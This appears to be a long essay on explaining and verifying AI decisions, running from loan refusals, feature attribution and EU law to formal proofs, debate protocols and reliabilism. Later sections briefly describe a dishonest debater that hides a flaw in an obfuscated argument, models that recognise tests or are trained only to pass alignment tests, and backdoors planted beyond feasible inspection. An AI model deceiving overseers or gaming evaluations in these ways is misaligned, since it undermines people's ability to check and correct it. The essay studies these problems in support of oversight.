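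*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) uses a suitably demanding standard for explanations. They must make people measurably better at new problems than learning from examples alone would, which is a stricter test than whether a program can put its knowledge into symbols that people can read. In the study, people used electrical circuits to learn a strategy for choosing informative examples, and then faced two related kinds of problem. Some worked alone, some had explanations from a language model, and some had short explanations by experts. The language model's explanations were not good enough to teach the strategy, and measures of their quality did not match what people learned from them. People can state this strategy in a sentence, so the failure is evidence of poor teaching rather than of a concept that people cannot grasp.

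### Whether a way of thinking could be wholly untranslatable

Quine's linguist had too many translations of "gavagai" to choose from, but a language might also be impossible to translate at all. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of this possibility. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories that supposedly organises experience, and Davidson treats two languages as sharing a scheme if people can translate one into the other. A wholly alien scheme would belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours, so we would need another way to tell that it was a language. Davidson considers two.

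One is that the language organises the world. But organising the world, like organising a closet, means arranging the things in it. If the alien language sorts things that we also recognise, we can start translating from those.

The other idea is that a conceptual scheme fits the evidence. A theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson replies that we don't understand truth separately from translation. For example, to say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, we have to translate it.

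An interpreter wouldn't help. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian, a language we can't translate. To know that they were translating Plutonian, we would have to trust our own translation of what they told us. The same goes for an AI assistant that claims to have understood a stronger model's concept.

This argument has little force against a single missing concept. Davidson accepts that we can understand local failures of translation when most translation succeeds, and people who study AlphaZero are in that position, since they know the rules, the aim and many of the program's concepts. But Davidson adds that in local cases nothing forces us to decide whether someone has different concepts or different beliefs. If a friend with good eyesight calls a ketch a "yawl" (both are two-masted sailing boats), the friend probably uses the word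 differently, but might have mistaken one boat for the other. The same ambiguity arises with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest that it differs from people partly in when it treats familiar ideas, such as the value of a queen, as relevant. One could call this a new concept or a new opinion about old ones, and the grandmasters could learn it without deciding which it was.

Thomas Nagel objects in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's view is a form of idealism, because it makes what exists depend on what we can think. According to *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Nagel is attacking the thesis that if something exists, then someone who counts as "one of us", with mental capacities not much above or below Nagel's own, could conceive of it. As Edward explains the argument, Nagel contrasts us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. There are truths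 that these people could never conceive of, and they would be wrong to conclude that those truths didn't exist. There might likewise be truths that other beings can conceive of and we never could.

Nagel is right that our limits don't determine what exists, but Davidson may not have denied it. *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) argues that Nagel's case is unconvincing and gives reason not to count Davidson as an idealist. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. Nagel and Davidson could both be right if there are concepts we can't grasp and we could never identify one.

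People can also easily mistake a concept they lack now for one they could never have. Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, thinks that understanding consciousness would take a view of the brain in which we could see the brain as tasting chocolate. He calls such a view "at the moment inconceivable", but doesn't share the philosopher Colin McGinn's belief that human minds can't solve the mind-body problem.

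People may have evidence that they lack a concept even if they can't identify it. Nagel's nine-year-olds could notice that the adults' bridges stay up while their own fall down, and infer that the adults know something they don't. But the adults might only be doing more calculations with the same ideas. Superhuman chess could also come from either unfamiliar concepts or more calculation, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and AlphaZero's victories alone don't show which. The grandmasters' improvement on the puzzles is better evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because they weren't calculating any faster.

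## Causes, reasons and what a person is owed

A grandmaster can use AlphaZero's moves without knowing the idea behind them. But when a bank rejects someone's loan application, the applicant wants to know why, and in Europe may have a legal right to an answer. The applicant could be asking about causes or about reasons. A cause is something that helped produce the decision, while a reason is a consideration in favor of it, which other people can challenge. For example, a software fault may cause a bank's program to reject an application without being a reason to reject it.

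In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) argues that people who ask why a system turned down their credit card application want a justification as well as a causal explanation. They worry that the system used the wrong criteria, perhaps ones that discriminate against foreigners.

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the distinction its best-known form in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). In his view, when we say that someone knows something, we place their mental state in the "logical space of reasons", where people who make a claim must be able to defend it, so we do more than describe that state. Robert Brandom, who developed the idea, compares a person who calls something red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The colour causes both to make the same sound, but only the person understands that the thing must therefore be coloured and can't be green.

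Language models are harder to classify. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) cites an argument by Sambrotta that they only appear to reason, because they follow statistical patterns instead of norms of inference. But a model that calls a loan risky can usually say what follows from that and answer objections, which the parrot can't do. Its answers still don't show whether the reasons it gives influenced its decision.

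Reasons can also be causes. Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. The reason they acted on is the one that caused the action. For example, a lender might reject an applicant because of their foreign name and record a missed payment as the reason, though it made no difference to the decision. So anyone who gives a reason for a decision claims both that the reason supports the decision and that the decision was based on it. People can settle the first claim by argument, but the second requires the kind of evidence that tests whether an explanation is faithful.

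### One refusal, four accounts

Suppose a lender's program computes

*score = 50 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments − 15 if the applicant moved house in the past year*

and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns €2,000 a month and has missed one payment, and the program has recorded a recent move. The score is 50 + 20 − 5 − 15 = 50, so the program refuses the loan. The lender could explain this in four ways.

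It could give feature weights, which show how much each input contributes to the gap between this score and the average score. If the average applicant earns €2,500 and has missed 0.4 payments, and a fifth of applicants have moved, the average score is 70. Income then accounts for 5 points of the 20-point gap, the missed payment for 3 and the move for 12.

The lender could name the nearest change that would have altered the result. Without the move, the score would have been 65, and with an income of €3,000 it would have been exactly 60. Without the missed payment it would have been 55, still a refusal. Which change is "nearest" depends on how the lender compares a thousand euros a month with a change of address, so it has some freedom to choose the answer it prefers.

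An explanation could describe the mechanism. Suppose the program records a move whenever the address on the form differs from the one on file a year earlier. If the applicant's street was renamed, the program records a move that never happened. In a trained network, an account of the mechanism might instead show that an internal state combined the applicant's address and name to guess their nationality.

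Finally, it could offer a justification, for instance that people who have recently moved default more often and that a lender may fairly take this into account.

| Account | What the applicant learns | What the applicant can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | The move counted most against them | Whether the record of a move is correct |
| Nearest change | Without the move, they would have got the loan | The same record, now knowing that correcting it would change the result |
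| Mechanism | A renamed street counts as a move | The way the program processes everyone's address |
| Justification | The lender thinks movers are a bad risk | Whether that is true, and whether it is fair to use it |

The first three accounts are about causes. An applicant could have a complete description of the mechanism and still not know whether a recent move ought to count, since someone may have moved to take a better job. A justification alone may not show what caused the refusal. The lender could defend the refusal by pointing to the missed payment, which is sensible to consider, even though the program would have refused the loan without it. To contest the decision properly, the applicant needs a justification and enough causal evidence to check that the decision was actually based on it.

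The justification can come from the people who use an AI system, if they are able to explain the decisions they base on it. This is a more modest aim than expecting the system to explain its own reasoning, which Müller thinks would require far more moral autonomy than people currently attribute to such systems.

### Why a decision can be hard to see into

Lenders often can't give all four accounts, or choose not to. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know every element of it that matters to what they can learn from it. The same program can therefore be opaque to an applicant but clear to its programmer. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) explains that people can't directly inspect most of a simulation's steps because there are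 too many to follow.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) adds other sources of opacity. A company may keep its method secret, the person asking may lack the training to understand it, or the program may work in a way that doesn't match how people think. Burrell's example of this last source is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's hidden units don't divide the task into parts like these.

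Better interpretability tools do little about secrecy, which usually ends only when a court, a legislator or the owner acts. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when an institution could find out the reasons for its decision but the person affected can't. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, seems to be an example. Doboszewski and Elder note that it is proprietary, but that its documentation suggests it isn't too complex to understand.

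Lack of training is easier to deal with, since experts can explain a method in ordinary language or act for the person affected. When a computation has too many steps to check, tools can pick out the few parts that seem to have decided a case, so that a person has only those to check, although the rest remains unexplained. Time is also a constraint. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

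Tools can reduce the mismatch with human categories only where people already have a suitable concept or can learn one, as the grandmasters seem to have done. Müller also describes a "deep" opacity that no tool could remove. Nobody can know everything a set of data might reveal, because someone may later combine it with other data or invent a better method of analysis. A lender that publishes anonymous records can't rule out that someone will eventually identify the customers.

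### Explanations made after the fact

Most of the tools that companies use to explain automated decisions study how a program's output depends on its input and summarise the result, without examining the program's internal workings. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) describes the two best known, LIME and SHAP. LIME varies parts of the input, such as words or patches of an image, and fits a simple model to the program's responses around that one case. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the expected output when added, and averages the results. These averages are the feature weights in the loan example.

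Such methods can expose real mistakes. Demichelis gives the example of an image classifier that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them, because the wolves in its training pictures were all in snow. But LIME's inventors conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model.

Cynthia Rudin (2019) uses this to argue against after-the-fact explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If an explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin proposes using models simple enough to read from the start.

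Rudin's best-known example is a set of three rules that predicted new arrests in data from Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check each of these facts in a minute, and can object that the first rule depends only on age and sex. Being readable doesn't make the rules fairer, but it lets the defendant dispute a specific fact or rule.

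This evidence comes from data in tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or income. Many loan decisions use such data, and a lender that prefers a black box for them should have to show what it gains. But nobody has a readable set of rules that can do what a language model does with an inspection report or a letter from a customer. For such tasks, people have to either explain a complex model or not use one.

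Mathematical results have since made Rudin's doubts more precise. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods with two properties that sound desirable. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its weights for the sum of two models equal the sums of its weights for each. SHAP and integrated gradients, another common method, have both properties.

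Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant's score is 5 points below average. A complete method has to give income a weight of −5. But earning €100 more could raise the score in one such model and, because of a quirk of training, lower it in another with the same average. The weight is −5 in both, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a pay rise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, when the model could be any of a fairly rich class that includes neural networks, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like this one, or at working out whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

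A defender of SHAP can reply that it correctly divides up the difference from the average, and that the mistake lies in reading the weights as advice. The theorems also concern what can happen across a wide range of models, and for the lender's simple sum, the weights do show that a higher income would help. These replies are fair, but anyone who relies on the weights must then show that they are a reliable guide for the model in question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For the applicant's question, this is the nearest-change account, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed as a form of explanation in 2018. It can take many runs when there are many inputs, and each run tests only a change that someone thought to try.

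A language model can give reasons for its decisions in fluent prose, but those reasons may leave out what decided the answer, and they can be wrong about why a choice works. Chacón Sartori had language models tune a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, and separately choose the settings for training a model. With the compiler, where the models could see little of what was happening, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points. In the other task, the explanations did better by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader would be unwise to judge such an explanation by its coherence. Two tasks are a small basis for a general claim, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point swing between them runs from 33 to 91.

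### Whether people do any better

Critics of these demands object that people can't meet them either. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a theory of what would plausibly cause it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much the same when it explained its addition with the method taught in schools.

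In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some explained their choice by details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The effect also appeared with moral questions. When some of the same researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a survey, 69% of 160 participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many then argued for it.

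Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* to argue that people apply a double standard to humans and algorithms. People accept a judge's explanation of a ruling based on the judge's beliefs and aims, without asking about the neurons involved, even though the judge may have little insight into what really happened. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should be given at the same level. Demanding details of a program's inner architecture is stricter than necessary and may not help the person affected.

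One answer is that people share concepts. When a loan officer calls an applicant unreliable, the applicant knows roughly what the officer was looking for and what would count as evidence against that judgment. A network may have no internal state that corresponds to "unreliable", so a similar explanation of its decision could fail to describe anything in the network.

People can also answer questions, though questioning them is a poor way to find out what caused a choice. The participants who received the wrong photograph answered fluently and were wrong. But officers who give a reason for refusing an applicant commit themselves to it, and the applicant can ask why they approved someone else to whom the same reason applied.

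The third answer is that people bear responsibility. Wood and Rebera argue that machines lack the human capacity for moral responsibility, so organisations should give people a prominent place in any system that uses opaque AI. They add that this doesn't guarantee real control, since people may not understand the system or may defer to it too readily. An officer who only reads out a score is responsible in name but has no reasons to give for the decision.

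Zerilli and colleagues are right that a refused applicant rarely needs an explanation of the whole mechanism. Their argument is less convincing against a demand for evidence that the stated reason made a difference. Developers can easily supply that evidence by running the program again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer's mind. More is also at stake, because a lender may use the same program on a million applicants, while an officer's private prejudice affects only the people that officer sees. A good record may justify relying on an opaque method for some purposes, but it doesn't show whether a particular applicant's refusal was sound.

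### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what this means, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

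According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment, the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

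Of the four accounts, this most resembles the nearest change, with enough of the mechanism to make it intelligible. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible story that played no part in the decision. The explanation is meant to let the customer challenge the decision, but the ruling doesn't oblige the company to show that its criteria are good.

A company can no longer withhold this information from a customer just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National laws can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

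This right has a gap, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so it can apply when an official reads a score and then decides. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Asking for the main elements is closer to asking for reasons. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

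Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article's practical effect is therefore likely to be limited, because the GDPR already provides a similar right.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published that July, postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so formally the article has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. The legislators did not spell out what the right means in the meantime.

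If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to organisations using it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt a private lender from Article 86 even after December 2027 if it kept an older scoring system unchanged. Public authorities using such systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

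## Checking a result without following the reasoning

A refused loan applicant needs to know the reasons for the decision, but a mathematician can accept a theorem by checking its proof, without knowing how anyone found it. If people could check other claims that way, they could rely on answers from a network whose internal states they can't read.

### What a proof checker checks

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each one is an axiom, a definition or an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, this is a proof that two even numbers, *a* and *b*, add up to an even number:

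1. *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n* (definition of "even").
2. *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* (substitution).
3. *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*) (distributive law).
4. *a* + *b* is even (definition of "even" again).

A proof checker is a program that compares each line of a proof with the rule given for it. If line 3 ended in "+ 1", the checker would reject the proof. This comparison is simple, so a fairly small program can do it, even if the proof was hard to find. In Lean, a language that many mathematicians use for formal proofs, this program is called the kernel.

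### Proofs too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that the proof was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could read it through and grasp it as a whole, as they can with a traditional proof. He therefore thought that part of the evidence for the theorem was closer to an experiment.

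Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician, Simon, so brilliant that colleagues started accepting results on Simon's word and eventually counted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form. Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what makes it a proof.

Formal proof has strengthened Teller's side. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in which a proof checker verified every step, including the program that deals with the arrangements. Anyone can recheck a formal proof by running it through another checker, which they couldn't do with Simon's word. Tymoczko was still right that this knowledge depends on machines working properly.

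Formal proofs have since become far longer. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents at Anthropic took a little under two weeks to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code in the proof. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. The proof follows Andrew Wiles's argument from the 1990s, which specialists already understood, so the formal version mainly adds certainty.

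That certainty depends on the checker working correctly. The security firm Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let it accept an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it (Trail of Bits, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). An obvious safeguard is to check each proof with several kernels written by different programmers, because they are less likely to share a mistake.

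### Finding, checking and understanding

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a certain quantity calculated from a polynomial map never changes, the map must be reversible. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that a single counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture. A mathematician can check one by calculating that quantity and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

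The invariant subspace problem shows how unreliable human checking can be. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, for instance by rotating and stretching it. With finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every such operator has at least one line whose points stay on that line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics. Does every operator that stretches by a limited amount keep some closed subspace within itself, apart from the point zero and the whole space? (A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every sequence in it that has one.)

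*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes two earlier attempts at the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew their proof. Per Enflo also argued for yes in 2023, but other mathematicians never confirmed his argument. On 14 November 2026 an internal Claude model proved in five pages that the answer is no, by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof, a formal version was verified in Lean, and within days of the proof's publication the mathematician Cătălin Badea had written an explanation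 of the construction.

Understanding a result takes more than confirming it. Fortune (2026) quotes a description of understanding as making something "fit in your brain", so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Someone who understands a proof can also improve it, as happened with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower that exponent, or the exponent in the *n*³ steps needed to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

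Claude found an algorithm that refutes both assumptions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Their running times have exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², so the result matters mainly because it overturns the assumptions.

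The algorithm uses an old method of multiplying matrices but skips operations that affect only entries nobody needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. This one works because an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 has properties that make much of the work unnecessary. Once they understood this, they could extend the algorithm, for example to answer queries about entries not specified in advance. A Lean check alone would have shown that the assumptions were false, but it would not have given them the understanding they needed to extend the algorithm.

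In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) did similar work on a counterexample that four other mathematicians had found with AI assistance. It disproves the HRT conjecture, which was that copies of a suitable function, shifted in time and frequency, can never cancel out. Tao compares it with the cases in which the conjecture has been proved, which are up to three copies and any number of copies whose shifts all lie on a regular grid. The counterexample uses 12 copies, and all but one of their shifts lie on such a grid, so it is only just outside the proven cases.

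### Proving the right statement

A proof checker shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checks whether the Lean statement of the invariant subspace result matches the one in the paper. If the Lean statement had said "Banach space", a broader category, instead of "Hilbert space", the theorem would have been true but known since the 1980s. Without the word "closed", it would have been false, because every operator on Hilbert space keeps some non-closed subspace within itself.

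People therefore have to read the statement. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced the statement's terms back to their definitions and confirmed that it concerned closed subspaces of Hilbert space. The auditors also ran the proof through three kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program could compare the statement with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

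People can also prove exact statements about a neural network. The small network that compared two strain sensors subtracts twice its second neuron from its first and reports a fault if this output is above 0.5. Suppose the sensors can now send any number from 0 to 1, and both send at least 0.9. If *s* is the sum of the readings, the first neuron is *s* and the second is *s* − 1, so the output is 2 − *s*. Since *s* is at least 1.8, the output is at most 0.2, and the network never reports a fault for these readings. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of readings, which testing could not do.

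In a large network, nobody can simplify the whole calculation like this. A program can instead work out a range for each neuron and combine the ranges. If both readings are at least 0.85, the first neuron is between 1.7 and 2, and the second is between 0.7 and 1. The highest output these ranges allow is 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6, so the program can't rule out a fault report. The output actually can't exceed 0.3, because both neurons depend on the same sum. Such overestimates can build up from layer to layer, which is one reason it is hard to prove anything useful about a language model.

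Even a perfect proof about this network would cover only the numbers it receives, so it would not show that the sensors are still attached to the bridge. Similarly, a proof that a bridge can carry a given load assumes that the steel has the strength used in the engineer's equations.

A claim about honesty can look just as exact. Suppose a linear probe with weights *w* reads "safe" above a threshold *t*. Someone might then try to prove that

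*for every question in the set: if the model answers "safe", then w · activation > t*

A proof would cover every question in the set, including those nobody had tried. But it would establish honesty only if the probe reads the model's beliefs correctly, which the proof would not show. Mathematicians could check the Lean statement against an agreed definition of a closed subspace, but there is no agreed definition of a model's belief in terms of its activations.

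Claims about safety are often even less exact. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

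### Letting two models argue

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to judge claims that are exact but too large for a person to check. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who may know much less than either decides which has won. The method resembles an interactive proof, in which a weak checker settles a hard question by questioning a more powerful party.

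Suppose eight trucks weigh 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 2 tonnes, a total of 24, and the judge has time to weigh only one. Model A falsely claims the total is 21.

1. A must split its claim in two. It says that the first four trucks weigh 9 tonnes and the last four weigh 12.
2. Model B disputes the 12. A says that the fifth and sixth trucks weigh 7 tonnes together, and the last two weigh 5.
3. B disputes the 5. A says that the seventh truck weighs 3 tonnes and the eighth weighs 2.
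4. B disputes the 3. The judge weighs the seventh truck, finds that it weighs 6 tonnes, and rules for B.

A can choose where to put the error but can't avoid making one, because correct weights would add up to 24. If A had told the truth throughout, B could not have disputed any claim successfully. Checking a million trucks this way would take only about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle a much wider class of problems this way, including which player can force a win in some board games.

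Some experimental evidence supports debate with human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges hadn't read. The judges answered 88% correctly after reading a debate between two models, compared with 60% without any help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some firm evidence to rely on.

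Debate works only if the judge can get the last step right. If the judge's scales are faulty, the winning strategy is to predict their readings, much as the human simulator in the diamond vault example predicts what people will believe. The judge also learns only what the trucks weigh, which doesn't show whether A was lying about the total or mistaken.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In the truck example, B knows which figure is wrong. But Beth Barnes's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) describes how a dishonest model can make an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it contains a flaw but can't find it.

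Suppose *N* is the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. A falsely claims that *N* is prime, which means that no number from 2 to √*N* divides it. A splits this range into 1,000 smaller ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. B can be sure of that, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. But narrowing the range down to the divisor would mean factoring *N*, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with ordinary computers. B can only guess which claim is false, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A may not know which one it is either.

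The judge now has no good rule for deciding. If A wins whenever B can't point to the flaw, false arguments can win. If B wins just by insisting there is a flaw somewhere, B can defeat any long argument, including a true one. In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but most hard questions don't have one.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A, the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. B, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. A can challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that part.

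In the example, B could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. A doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it has no good way to show that any one estimate is wrong. If we treat the ranges as independent, the chance that all 1,000 claims are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So A's argument doesn't establish that *N* is prime, even though B never found the flaw.

But if B had said 99.99% for each range, the result would have been about 90%. A change too small for either side to justify would have reversed the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, meaning roughly that slight changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Under that assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The method improves on requiring B to find every flaw, but it may not help with important questions whose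 only known arguments are long and fragile.

### What the theory of computation rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits how programs can be checked but doesn't rule out checking them. It covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

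No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print "safe". If we add a final line that prints "safe" to a program that otherwise prints nothing, the new program will print "safe" exactly when the original finishes running. A checker that worked for every program could therefore tell whether the original finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case.

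The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, anyone can see that a program whose only line prints "unsafe" will never print "safe". A checker can also answer "don't know" in hard cases, and developers can choose to use only programs they can prove something about.

With unlimited time, someone could test a single pass through a neural network on every possible input, because there are finitely many inputs and the network takes a limited number of steps on each. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent verification here. But a network that reads 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and testers have time to try only a tiny fraction of them. And if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, someone can plant behaviours in some models that no feasible inspection will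 find.

### Trusting a good record

Most of what people want to know from a model has no formal proof, so they often judge the model by how often it has been right. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a version of this, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). In their view, people can be justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, even if they can't follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers, agreement with other methods, past successes and expert judgement.

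Doboszewski and Elder apply this idea to pictures of black holes. Radio telescopes on different continents record so little of the incoming signal that very different images fit the data, and an algorithm has to choose among them. Astronomers are also collecting data faster than they can analyse it, and machine learning could help. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods provide an independent check, but with that check in place they see little need for astronomers to understand the network. They worry more about the simulations of hot plasma that scientists would use to train it, because a network could do very well on simulated black holes and still be wrong about a real one.

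A good record can be strong evidence about cases of the same kind. If a model answers 3,000 independent, randomly chosen questions correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about one in 1,000. That calculation doesn't cover other kinds of questions. KataGo's record in ordinary games of Go, for example, didn't show how it would handle the ring attacks. A language model's test results may also fail to predict its behaviour outside tests if it recognises when it is being tested.

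People also use past behaviour to judge how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims their developers didn't intend, partly on the basis of the company's experience with earlier models. METR (2025) had already given weight to such experience, and to the models' limited capabilities, in its review of an Anthropic report. In its review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said that several weeks of public use without major incidents made it more confident that the risk was very low.

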